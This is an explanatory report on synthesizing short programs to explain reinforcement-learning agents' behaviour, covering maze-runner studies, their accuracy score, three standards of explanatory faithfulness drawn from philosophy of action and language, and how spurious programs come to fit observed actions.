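# Program-based explanations of agent behaviour: how to tell whether the program gives the agent's real reasons

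## What is a program-based explanation of an agent?

A program-based explanation of an agent is a short piece of code that reproduces what the agent did and is meant to explain why. An agent here is any system that chooses actions, such as a video game character, a simulated car or a robot in a maze. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a large collection of numbers adjusted by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely). Nobody can read the rule from these numbers, so researchers hope that a few lines of code can stand in for it.

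A program-based explanation is built from a record of the agent's behaviour. A state-action pair is one observed situation together with the action the agent took in it, such as "wall ahead, turned left". A sequence of these pairs is a trajectory. Researchers turn a trajectory into a program using program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Here the state-action pairs are the specification, with each state as an input and the agent's action as the output the program must give for it. A program is consistent with the observations if it gives the right output for every observed state. In *PLANS*, Dang-Nhu (2020) works on a demanding version of the task, in which the synthesizer receives only videos of an agent and must return a program that summarises the agent's policy.

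Every search of this kind needs a language to search in, and general-purpose languages allow far too many programs. Researchers therefore write a domain-specific language, a small programming language with only the elements that seem relevant to the task. Dang-Nhu points out that a program written over raw images can end up depending on the brightness of one pixel in an 80 by 80 picture, which is no use to a reader, so he restricts conditions to high-level facts such as whether an enemy is present. This restriction keeps the programs readable, but it also determines, before anyone has examined the agent, which reasons an explanation can give.

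### The program as controller, and the program fitted afterwards

Once the search has found a program, the program can either control the agent or describe the neural network that continues to control the agent.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used the program itself to control the agent. Their main test was a car-racing simulator. They supplied a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the shape of the programs. Here it allowed a program to switch between several PID controllers, a standard engineering type that computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The search had to find the controllers' numbers and the conditions for switching. It started from a neural network that had already learned to drive and looked for programs with similar outputs. After each round, the current program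 drove a lap, and the researchers recorded the situations it encountered and added the network's action in each one to the examples used in the search. Without this last step, no program completed a lap on either track within the twelve-hour limit.

The printed program for acceleration can read 29 sensors but uses only two measurements, the car's position relative to the middle of the track and the engine speed. If the car is almost exactly in the middle, the program adjusts the engine speed towards a target of 0.44; otherwise the target is 0.40. The synthesized programs were slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track and about 159 against 110 on the harder one.

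When such a program drives the car, it contains the reason the car accelerated, because the program is the decision rule. We can also prove things about the car by proving them about the program. For example, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings have barely changed over the last few steps, the acceleration command cannot change by more than a fixed amount.

None of this applies to the neural network that guided the search, which drove differently from the program. On the easier track, the network's steering commands varied more than four times as much as the program's (standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.13). The program also finished its laps on four tracks it had never encountered, while the network crashed on all of them. Using the program to explain the network would therefore make the network seem steadier and more adaptable than it was. Verma and colleagues don't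 use the program this way. They used the network to find a program that drove well and that people could read.

Other researchers do want to explain the network. They fit a program afterwards to a policy that stays in control. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) and much of the literature call such a program a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that approximates the original. In an early example, *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) recorded one game of Pong played by a trained network and searched for a formula that gave the paddle's movements from the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Their second-best formula moves the paddle to close the vertical distance to the ball. The best one gives slightly more weight to the paddle's own position, which damps the motion, and from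 this they concluded that the network had learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle. When the formula played 100 games, it averaged 11.1 points, compared with the network's 18.9. They attributed the difference to the detector that supplied the positions, which missed some of what the network had learned to extract from the screen. That is plausible, but it means that the network used information that the program leaves out. Their conclusion about what the network had learned also rests on a coefficient in a formula that fits.

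A program can also differ from the agent it imitates by performing better. In *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2022), programs fitted to a network in a fruit-gathering game earned an average reward of 0.82 on the small grid where the network had trained, while the network earned 0.98. On the next larger grid, the programs earned 0.71 and the network 0.27, though the network had to play there with a restricted view because its input size was fixed. The programs' higher reward on the larger grid is useful to someone who needs a controller, but it is still a discrepancy if the programs are meant to explain the network.

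Researchers still fit programs to behaviour. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), for instance, a large language model writes the candidate programs in Python. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fit programs for a different purpose. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, they turn neural policies into small programs to compare how interpretable different kinds of policy are, and they note that the field has no clear definition of interpretability. The rest of this report is about fitted programs, which can be easy to read and still give a wrong account of the network.

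### A maze runner, step by step

The clearest example is a series of papers on an agent that runs through a maze. The two main papers are *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) and *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024). A workshop paper, *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023), came before both.

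The agent is a neural network trained to find the exit of a maze. At each step, it sees only a five-by-five-cell window of the maze and the compass direction it is facing. Each cell in the window is empty or contains a wall or the goal. The environment rotates the window so that the agent always occupies the same place in it and faces the same way, which means cell (2,1) is always directly ahead. The agent can move forward one cell or turn 90 degrees left or right in place.

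The domain-specific language resembles Lisp, an old programming language in which every expression is a nested list with the operation written first. It contains the three actions, small whole numbers for coordinates, the four compass directions and the three kinds of object. It also has an operation that fetches the object at a given position, tests of whether two objects or two directions are the same, and the usual "if", "and", "or" and "not". A program receives the current window and direction and returns an action. A very simple one, which will serve as the running example under the name program A, is this:

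```
(if (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) wall-obj)
    left-action
    forward-action)
```

In words, the program is "turn left if the cell ahead is a wall, otherwise go forward." The language has no way to refer to the past. If the agent turned left because it had already tried the corridor on the right, no program in this language could express that reason, though some program might well reproduce the turn.

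Ideally, one program would reproduce a complete run. In the workshop paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues tried this on 14 recorded runs of 18 to 145 steps, but none of their four search methods reproduced any of them. They then split the runs into five-step pieces, which gave them 229 smaller tasks that the search could handle. Both later papers also split the runs, starting with three-step pieces and lengthening them as the search succeeds. In the 2023 version, the pieces get longer whenever the programs reproduce at least a tenth of the data.

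The system then searches for programs that reproduce each piece, and the papers compare several search methods. DreamCoder, a program synthesis system by Ellis and colleagues, assigns a probability to every building block of the language and tests programs against the piece, from most to least probable, until it has enough solutions or 720 seconds have passed. A neural network can adjust the probabilities so that promising programs are tried sooner. The alternative is CodeT5, a language model for code. Eberhardinger and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs, ran them, and trained the model to recover each program from the behaviour it produced. Given a piece of the maze agent's trajectory, the model writes 100 candidate programs, and a filter removes those that fail to reproduce the piece.

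The 2024 paper replaces both with genetic programming, which breeds programs. It starts with a population of 1,000 random ones, changes parts of them at random, swaps parts between them, and favours those with the highest fitness. For a program $\rho$ and a set $D$ of data to imitate, the fitness is

$$\text{Fitness}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 + N_D - \sum_{\tau \in D} f(\rho,\tau) + 0.025 \cdot \text{size}(\rho)}$$

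where $N_D$ is the size of the data set and $f(\rho,\tau)$ is 1 if the program reproduces the piece $\tau$ from beginning to end and 0 if it does not. A program thus gains by reproducing more pieces and loses a little by being long. The agent's network appears nowhere in the formula. Neither does it appear in the tests that DreamCoder and the filter apply; in all three methods the recorded actions are the only contact between the program and the thing it is meant to explain.

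After each round, the system finds parts that recur in the successful programs and adds them to the language as new functions. These functions form a library, and later searches can use each one as a single component. Eberhardinger and colleagues found 17 such functions for the maze with DreamCoder and 27 with the language model. They also treat the library itself as evidence of which concepts the agent has learned. In the genetic programming paper, two of the first five functions to emerge were "is the cell ahead a wall?" and "turn left if the condition holds, otherwise go forward". Together they form program A, and Eberhardinger and colleagues use this combination to illustrate how the library is useful.

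A library shows which concepts were useful for writing programs that fit, but not whether the network has those concepts. In the workshop paper, the two search-based methods, one of them DreamCoder, produced libraries in which every function that read the map read the same cell, (0,0), in the corner of the window. The language model's programs often read the cell ahead. All these programs passed the same test of reproducing the agent's actions, but after inspecting them, Eberhardinger and colleagues judged that the search methods had not found programs that represent the agent's decision process.

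The last step produces the explanation that a user would see. The system runs a program on each state of the piece, logs every function call with its inputs, and colours the cells that the program reads. The picture is supposed to show which parts of the maze were responsible for the action. The 2023 paper gives as its main example a program that reproduces 24 consecutive steps. It is hard to follow as printed, since it consists of six functions nested inside one another, but it can be worked out by hand. Like program A, it turns left if there is a wall ahead. If the cell ahead is empty, it normally goes forward, with one exception: it turns left when the cell at the agent's left is also empty and so is a certain cell three ahead and two to the left. (When the agent faces one particular compass direction, that distant cell must hold the goal instead.)

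The distant cell is yellow in the picture, like the other two. The network may have used it. It is at least as plausible that the search needed some condition to separate a few left turns from the forward moves around them, and this cell happened to provide one. The 24 matching actions are consistent with either explanation.

### What the accuracy score counts

The 2023 papers measure success by a score they call accuracy. Let $D$ be a set of $N$ pieces, let $\tau$ stand for one piece, which consists of state-action pairs $(s,a)$, and let $P$ be the set of all programs that a method has synthesized. Then

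$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in D} f(P,\tau)$$

where $f(P,\tau)$ is 1 if at least one program in $P$ outputs the action $a$ for every pair $(s,a)$ in the piece, and 0 otherwise. In words, accuracy is the share of pieces for which the method found some program that gets every step right.

A program that gets 23 steps out of 24 right gets no credit for that piece. The score is still very lenient, because a piece counts as explained if any program in the set reproduces it. If there are three pieces and each of three programs reproduces a different one and fails on the other two, accuracy is 100 percent, even though the programs may disagree about what to do in the same state and no single program describes the agent. Eberhardinger and colleagues say that they could not use a more appropriate measure as long as they were imitating pieces of runs.

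High accuracy means that the method can usually find a program that fits what the agent has already done, not that the program can predict what the agent will do. The final evaluation uses fresh runs of the agent, but the language model sees each test piece, including the actions, before it writes candidate programs for that piece. The search methods likewise search for a program for each piece, within a time limit.

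In the workshop paper, the methods handled pieces of up to 30 steps, and the language model with a library did best. In the later 2023 paper, they handled up to 50, and the ranking was reversed. In the maze, the search-based methods handled pieces almost twice as long as the neural ones did. This may be partly because the programming language had changed between the papers, so that every comparison of objects had to involve at least one cell of the map. The 2023 paper also covers two simplified Atari games, Asterix and Space Invaders, and complete runs in its environments can last up to 1,000 steps.

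Eberhardinger and colleagues report that genetic programming imitates sequences twice as long as DreamCoder can, although DreamCoder does better on sequences of up to about 35 steps. Genetic programming was also much faster, taking about 14 minutes to work up from pieces of three steps to pieces of nine, compared with 295 minutes for DreamCoder and 534 minutes for the language model with its library.

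### The authors' own warnings

All three maze papers describe programs as inherently interpretable, and the abstract of the 2024 paper says that executing them can explain "why the agent chooses a particular action". Further in, Eberhardinger and colleagues caution that their explanations can currently be incorrect, because the programs imitate only parts of a run. They consider programs for longer sequences more reliable, since these cover more of the policy.

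In the 2024 paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that with short sequences it is much easier to find a program with a false explanation, meaning one that highlights cells that had nothing to do with the agent's decision. In an extreme case, a program that goes forward without reading any cell perfectly reproduces a sequence of three forward moves. They also suspect that functions added to the library early, from short sequences, are sometimes useless later because the programs they came from explained the behaviour incorrectly. They therefore ask how to assess whether an explanation is correct, but leave the question to future work.

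Their preference for longer sequences seems right, since each additional step is another chance for a wrong program to fail, but how much it helps depends on which situations the extra steps contain. The workshop paper's library of 114 functions includes program A itself and another function, program B, which turns left if the cell ahead is not empty and otherwise goes forward. A tests for a wall instead, and the two choose different actions only when the goal is directly ahead. On a stretch of corridor where that never happens, either both programs reproduce the agent's behaviour or neither does, however long the stretch is.

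## What would make such an explanation correct?

Program B is wrong about any runner that steps into the goal. Whether program A is right about such a runner is harder to say, because there are three standards of correctness, each stricter than the one before:

1. The program chooses the same actions as the agent in the situations the agent normally meets.
2. The program chooses the same actions as the agent when someone changes the inputs at will.
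3. The program goes through the same internal steps as the agent.

A user who wants to forecast where the runner will be in ten steps, in a maze like the ones it has always run in, needs only a program that matches its behaviour in normal situations. The program doesn't have to reflect how the runner chooses its moves. A user who plans to change the maze, say by moving the goal into a corridor, needs a program that meets the second standard, because nobody has recorded the effect of that change. An engineer who wants to repair the network, or to trust it when part of it fails, needs a program that meets the third standard, because she has to know whether the network contains anything that detects walls before she can adjust it.

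The first two standards are easy to write down. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $P$ the program, $S$ the set of all possible inputs and $N$ the smaller set that the agent normally meets. Agreement in normal situations means that

$$P(s) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in N$$

and the second standard, met on every possible input, requires the same equation for every $s \in S$. The program and the policy are then extensionally equivalent, which means that they give the same output on every possible input, whatever their internal steps. No equation between outputs can express the third standard.

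$S$ is usually far too large to test. For the maze runner, 25 cells with three possible contents each and four directions allow up to $3^{25} \times 4$ inputs, or about 3.4 trillion, most of which don't look like mazes.

### Two programs that no input can separate

With two short programs, we can often establish equivalence by reading them. Program E is "go forward if the cell ahead is empty or is the goal, otherwise turn left":

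```
(if (or (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) empty-obj)
        (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) goal-obj))
    forward-action
    left-action)
```

Here is what A and E do with each possible content of the cell ahead.

| Cell ahead | Program A | Program E |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | Finds a wall; turns left | Finds neither an empty cell nor the goal; turns left |
| Empty | Finds no wall; goes forward | Finds an empty cell; goes forward |
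| Goal | Finds no wall; goes forward | Finds that the cell is not empty, then finds the goal; goes forward |

Neither program reads any other cell, so these three rows cover all 3.4 trillion inputs. If A meets the second standard for some runner, E does too. But they cannot both match the runner's internal steps, because only A tests for walls. E turns left when two other tests have failed.

This difference matters when a part breaks. If the wall test in A always returns "no", A goes forward everywhere and becomes program D. If the goal test in E always returns "no", E turns left in front of the goal and becomes program B. An engineer who used A to repair a runner that worked like E would look for a wall detector that the runner doesn't have.

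A and E would also behave differently if the designers added a fourth kind of object to the maze, such as a puddle, because A would go forward into it and E would turn left. Whether two programs are extensionally equivalent always depends on which inputs count as possible.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem in explaining human action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes. Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. On Davidson's account, a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. He also alerts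 a burglar, but not intentionally, since he neither wanted to nor knew that he would.

The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quote the central passage, where Davidson says that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. For example, a woman who walks to work may want both to exercise and to save the bus fare. Either reason makes the walk reasonable, but she may have walked only for the exercise. Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context or a pattern. Both of her reasons do that, so the pattern doesn't capture what we mean when we say she walked because she wanted the exercise. Davidson saw no way to capture it except to say that this reason caused the walk.

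Against Davidson, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that his side must also say some reasons are stronger than others to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another. People who deny that reasons are causes can say this too.

The reason also has to cause the action in the right way, as Davidson recognised. In a later paper, he imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Speaks notes that it is hard to say what the right way for a reason to cause an action is.

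Davidson was writing about wants and beliefs, but his distinction also applies to programs, even if the maze runner has neither. Program A describes something that would make sense of a left turn. To give the reason for the turn in a sense like Davidson's, it must also describe what produced the turn and by which causal route. This is a loose form of the third standard, because Davidson requires the right cause and the right kind of route but not a match at every step.

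### Fitting a rule and following it

A few years after Davidson, Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, made a similar distinction about grammar. He imagined two English grammars that count exactly the same strings of words as sentences, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Some Danish schoolboys learn English from the Latin-style grammar and others from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, because both describe it accurately, but each guides only the boys who learned it, because a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause it.

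Quine held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. Two grammars can both fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it, because the speakers can't state the rules of either. By this test, no program guides the network of a maze-running agent.

Quine argued against Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, so that one of two extensionally equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. He did not dismiss the idea, but he wanted to know what evidence could support it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real would not help, because we have no test yet for what the question means. Their judgements of which strings are sentences would not help either, because the grammars agree on all of them. Quine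 suggested that the evidence might be a disposition to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others. Without some such observable difference, the second standard can still apply on his view, but the third has no meaning.

According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that Chomsky answered these arguments, though King disagrees.

### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

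Gareth Evans's "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) describes evidence of roughly the kind Quine wanted. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, works through the main example, a small language with ten names and ten predicates. Each of its 100 sentences joins one predicate to one name.

Theory T1 gives the meanings of these sentences in 100 separate axioms. One of them states that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Theory T2 needs only 21 axioms. Ten specify who each name stands for (a stands for John), and ten specify which things each predicate is true of (F is true of bald things). The last states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whoever its name stands for. We can derive all 100 of T1's axioms from T2, so the two theories are extensionally equivalent, like programs A and E.

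Evans read these theories as descriptions of causal states in a speaker. If T1 is right about her, she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If T2 is right, she has 20, one for each word. Understanding a sentence then involves two of these states, and each state helps her understand ten sentences.

A T1 speaker and a T2 speaker respond in the same way to every sentence as long as nothing changes, but they learn and forget differently. A T2 speaker who has met "a" in some sentences and "F" in others can understand "Fa" the first time she hears it, while a T1 speaker has to learn it separately. If illness destroys the T2 speaker's state for "a", she loses ten sentences, and if she loses "F" as well, she loses nineteen in total. A T1 speaker can lose a single sentence and keep the rest. Evans thought that a good account of a speaker's nervous system would settle which kind of speaker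 she is, but that such patterns would already be strong evidence.

Wright accepts that the patterns would be significant but denies that they favour T2. He argues that we could keep T1 and add a separate claim that a single state in the speaker's brain is involved in her understanding of every sentence containing "a". He also points out that Evans describes 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. Nothing in the speaker corresponds to the axiom about joining words, and T2 does not work without that axiom.

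Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, found a further difficulty, which a philosopher's blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), explains. Suppose a speaker stores all 100 sentence meanings separately, as in T1, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, she loses whole groups of sentences that share a word. She forgets exactly as a T2 speaker would, although the theory in her head is T1. Davies concluded that the causal structure must also be sensitive to the information it carries, and he added a test of how speakers revise what they know. According to the post, this probably doesn't solve the problem, since someone might invent a similar story about revision. Likewise, a network could break down in the pattern that a program predicts without going through the program's steps.

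Evans also denied that speakers believe the axioms. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep their family away from it or take small doses to build up resistance, whereas a rat that the food has made sick just avoids it. The speaker's state for "a" is like the rat's disposition, because its only use is in speaking and understanding the language. The blog post goes further and concludes that such a state is not knowledge of any kind and has no connection to reasons. If that is right, going through every step of program A would not give a network reasons in the sense in which a person has them. The program would still meet the third standard, which requires only that it correctly describe how the network comes to turn left.

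### Which steps have to match?

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) helps to clarify what "the same internal steps" means by distinguishing three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers what form the information takes and what steps transform it. The level of implementation covers the physical parts. For example, a cash register adds up prices, in decimal or binary, using cogs or chips. Programs A and E compute the same thing by different algorithms. Because the third standard concerns the algorithm, a network could meet it without containing anything that looks like Lisp.

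*Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* quotes a more exact condition for a physical system to carry out a computation. We must be able to pair the system's internal states with those of the computation so that, for every transition from one computational state to another, the physical state paired with the first reliably causes the physical state paired with the second.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. A and E are weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence also requires the same sequence of cognitive states, produced by the same rules. Pylyshyn thinks psychologists already rely on this distinction. Suppose two theories predict a person's responses and reaction times equally well. The first calculates the times from an equation, while the second derives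 them from the number of operations performed. Psychologists would prefer the second.

In the maze, program E needs two tests for a wall and one for an empty cell, while A always needs one. If a runner worked like E and performed its tests one after another, it would therefore take longer at walls than at empty cells. Many policies don't provide this timing evidence, because an ordinary feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every input. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations instead.

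Pylyshyn argues, against Quine, that a well-defined claim about internal rules is a legitimate scientific claim even before anyone knows how to test it.

He also observes that people who describe a system as having rules may mean different things. They may mean only that the rules together give the right outputs, that groups of rules correspond to something in the system, or that each rule does, in which case it matters whether there are 30 rules or 40. The strongest claim is that even the symbols within a rule and their arrangement have counterparts in the system. The early stages of human vision do not meet this last condition. They work as if they assumed that light usually comes from above and that the distance to surfaces mostly changes gradually, but nobody believes that the visual system consults a statement of these assumptions.

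### Could a reliable pattern be all there is?

Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to search for an inner cause. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he compared two explanations of why a pane of glass broke: that a stone hit it, and that it was brittle. The stone's impact was an event that caused the break. To call the glass brittle is to say that it would break if struck, not to report another event inside it. Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the same way as brittleness explains the break. A man boasts from vanity if boasting is the sort of thing he does whenever he sees a chance to win admiration.

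Daniel Dennett defended a related view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. "Real Patterns" (1991) adds that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete listing, even if the description gets some details wrong. Dennett also argues there that two observers may prefer different patterns, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

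On Ryle's view, an explanation must meet the second standard, at least in the situations a disposition covers, because a disposition is a matter of what someone would do. On Dennett's view, it must meet the first standard and enough of the second for its predictions to hold when circumstances change, though some errors are acceptable. Neither view requires the program's internal steps to match the agent's.

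Ryle could answer Davidson's challenge about the woman who walks to work by asking what she would do if the bus were free. If she would still walk, the fare was not her reason. We can tell program A from program B in the same way, by putting the goal in front of the runner and watching what it does. But A and E behave the same on every input, so no such test can tell them apart. Ryle and Dennett can say that both programs give the same reason for turning left, which is that there is a wall ahead. The engineer with a broken runner still needs to know which program describes it, but Dennett could say that she is asking about the runner's design, which he treated separately under the design stance.

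So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a "reason". Researchers can avoid much of it by saying which standard they claim a program meets. A claim that the runner turns because of walls may need to meet only the second standard, while a claim that it turns because a wall detector fires must meet the third.

### When there is no short program

There may be no short program that is right about a network by the second or third standard, because reinforcement learning doesn't require the network to rely on a few clear tests rather than on thousands of small influences.

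Suppose a wall directly ahead adds 10 points to a score for turning left. Every other wall in the window adds or subtracts up to one point, depending on where it is, and the runner turns left if the total is above 5. Program A usually gives the right action, because the wall ahead has the largest effect on the total, but in some crowded windows the small contributions add up to enough to change the result. An exact program would need the points for every cell, and a reader would learn little from it. Real networks combine many layers of such sums.

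Some program always fits, since we could list the action for every input. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* allows for this extreme case, in which an agent needs as many internal states as there are observations, but its method looks for a much shorter program. The researchers instruct the language model to assume that the agent moves between a finite number of internal states in a fixed way, even if the real agent acts partly at random and makes sophisticated plans. The method then gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to the action a candidate program predicts and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ among the other actions as noise. This is reasonable for prediction. If we read the program as an explanation, though, the noise may include systematic responses by the agent, and the search favours short programs whether or not a short program describes the agent's decisions.

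If no short program matches the agent exactly, we can ask how close a program comes. For actions, one measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the program and the agent choose the same action. Fidelity depends heavily on which states we count. Suppose a runner follows program A, and someone explains it with program B, which is wrong only when the goal is directly ahead. On a run of 50 steps that ends with the step into the goal, B is wrong only on the last step, so its fidelity is 98 percent. If we instead count all possible inputs equally, the goal is directly ahead in one third of them, so B's fidelity is about 67 percent.

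Internal steps can also match to a degree. In the invented network with the points, program A correctly includes the largest single influence, a wall ahead, but wrongly omits all the others. An engineer could use A to find the main contribution to a left turn, but not to guarantee that the runner turns at every wall.

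## How do wrong programs come to fit the observed behaviour?

Suppose a maze runner works exactly like program A, turning left if the cell ahead is a wall and otherwise going forward. A synthesizer that has only a record of the runner's moves may return a different program. A program is spurious if it matches the observations for reasons other than the agent's. It may fit because there are too few observations, because two inputs always change together, or because the situation in which it would go wrong never comes up. Sometimes the programming language cannot express the agent's reason, and then every program the search can find is wrong.

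### Too few observations

Program D always goes forward, so it fits every piece of a run in which the runner doesn't turn. If 80 percent of the runner's moves are forward and each move is independent of the others, D fits a piece of $n$ steps with probability $0.8^n$. It fits 51 percent of three-step pieces, 11 percent of ten-step pieces and 0.5 percent of 24-step pieces.

Real moves are not independent, because a runner goes forward many times along a corridor before it turns. Suppose it repeatedly moves forward 12 times and then turns left three times to make a right turn. Its moves are still 80 percent forward, but D now fits only 20 percent of ten-step pieces and no 24-step pieces.

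D is only one candidate, and a search may try a great many. Suppose it tries a million programs, and each one matches the runner's action at each step with probability 1/3, as if it picked one of the three actions at random. The expected number of programs that fit all $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3^n}$$

which is about 37,000 for three steps and 17 for ten. It falls below one only at 13 steps. The maze method begins with three-step pieces, so on these assumptions the first programs it finds would each be one of tens of thousands that fit equally well.

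The calculation assumes that each program picks actions at random, so it overstates how useful additional steps are. A program that closely resembles A gives the same action as A in most situations, so a longer record may never rule it out.

### Inputs that change together

In a corridor that bends only to the left and never has the goal directly ahead, programs A and B choose the same actions as a third program, C. Program C turns left if the cells ahead and to the right are both walls, and otherwise goes forward. The table compares all three.

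| Situation | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell ahead | Forward | Forward | Forward |
| Wall ahead, wall on the right | Left | Left | Left |
| Wall ahead, right side open | Left | Left | Forward |
| Goal directly ahead | Forward | Left | Forward |

Only the situations in the top two rows occur in this corridor. At each bend there are walls ahead and on the right, so all three programs turn left. After the turn, the cell ahead is empty, so they all go forward. They agree on every step, however long the corridor is.

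C fits because whenever the runner meets a wall ahead, there is also a wall on the right. The difference between A and C matters to a user because the maze method explains an action by colouring the cells that the program reads. At a bend, it colours one cell for A and two for C. If the runner works like A, it ignores the cell on the right, but the user cannot tell that from the record.

Some rivals do fail in this corridor. A program that turns left whenever the cell on the left is empty gives the right action at the bend. But after the turn, the cell on the runner's left is the one it has just come from, which is empty, so the program turns left again while the runner goes forward. This one step is enough to rule out the program because the cell on the left is empty but there is no wall ahead.

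The 24-step program that Eberhardinger and colleagues printed may contain conditions that fit in the same way as C's. One candidate is its direction test. If the agent is facing direction 3, the program checks whether a distant cell holds the goal. Otherwise, it checks whether that cell is empty. They show three of the 24 states, and the agent is facing direction 0 or 1 in all of them. If we deleted the direction test and always checked for an empty cell, the program would still choose the same action as before in each of those three states.

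The test may have mattered in some of the other 21 states. DreamCoder, which found this program, tries more probable programs first. The version without the test is shorter and more probable, so the search would normally have found that version earlier if it had fitted all 24 steps. But even if the program needs the test to fit, the agent may not use the test. If the runner faces direction 3 at only one or two junctions, the test may just pick out a step that the rest of the program gets wrong.

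### Cases that never come up

Program B has a different defect, which shows only on the last step of a run, when the goal is directly ahead. If we cut a 100-step run into 20 five-step pieces, B reproduces the first 19 perfectly and gets only the last one wrong.

A program can also lack an entire action. The maze agent can turn right, but Programs A to E never do, and the 24-step program can only turn left or go forward. The 24-step program might still be correct about the steps it reproduces, but it is wrong whenever the agent turns right, so it cannot describe the whole policy. Its 24 matching actions don't show this because none of them is a right turn.

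### Why longer records stop helping

A new step can eliminate a program only if it presents a situation that the program has not already handled correctly. In the maze language, a program's action depends only on the current window and direction, so if the same input comes up again, the program gives the same action again. Let $V$ be the set of different states that the agent has visited. The set of consistent programs is

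$$C(V) = \{P : P(s) = \pi(s) \text{ for every } s \in V\}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, assumed here to depend only on the current state. The number of steps does not appear in this definition. If a runner spends 50 steps in a corridor but meets only four different inputs, the record contains four tests, not 50. Of the million guessing programs, we would expect about 12,000 to survive.

Programs that give the same output in every state in $V$ either all fit the observed behaviour or all fail to fit it, so a million more steps in the left-bending corridor would not distinguish A from B or C.

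Eberhardinger and colleagues prefer longer sequences, which will often contain new situations in a varied maze. But a well-trained agent may stay within a narrow range of situations because it has learned to avoid the others. Putting the agent in a situation where the rival programs disagree can then be more useful than recording more of its ordinary behaviour.

### Reasons that the language cannot express

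All these examples assume that the right program is among the candidates. But the maze language has no memory, so it cannot express the right program for a runner that relies on memory. Suppose a runner turns right at a junction, finds a dead end and comes back. Later, facing the same direction, it reaches another junction that looks exactly the same and turns left because it remembers the dead end. No program in the maze language can reproduce both turns, because it would have to give two different actions for the same input.

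If the synthesizer has to reproduce both turns in one piece, the search fails, which is a useful sign that the language is missing something. But if we cut the run between the two junctions, the search can find one program that turns right and another that turns left. Both programs fit their pieces and count as successes in the accuracy score, although neither refers to the dead end. The cut therefore hides the evidence that the language was inadequate.

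A richer language might include the right program, but it would also include more wrong ones. If we added memory to the maze language, a program could make the runner turn left if it had taken exactly seven steps, or if it had earlier passed an open cell on the right. In a short record, many such conditions would happen to be true at the left turns and false everywhere else.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

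Researchers who build question-answering systems have measured some of these effects. In semantic parsing, a system translates a question into a small program, called a logical form, and runs it on a table to get the answer. Often the training data contains only questions and their answers, so the system must search for logical forms that give the right answers, much as a synthesizer searches for programs that give an agent's actions. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, illustrate the problem with a table of an athlete's results, shown here without its column for the event:

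| Finishing place | Venue | Time | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Hungary | 47.12 | 2001 |
| 1st | Finland | 46.69 | 2003 |
| 11th | Germany | 46.62 | 2005 |
| 1st | Thailand | 182.05 | 2007 |
| 7th | China | 180.32 | 2008 |

Suppose the question about a table is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct logical form selects the rows with a first place, takes the last of them and returns its venue. One spurious logical form returns the venue with the longest time. Another takes the year in the bottom row, subtracts one and returns the venue for the resulting year, 2007. Both spurious forms give the right answer for this table but could easily fail if someone changed a few cells.

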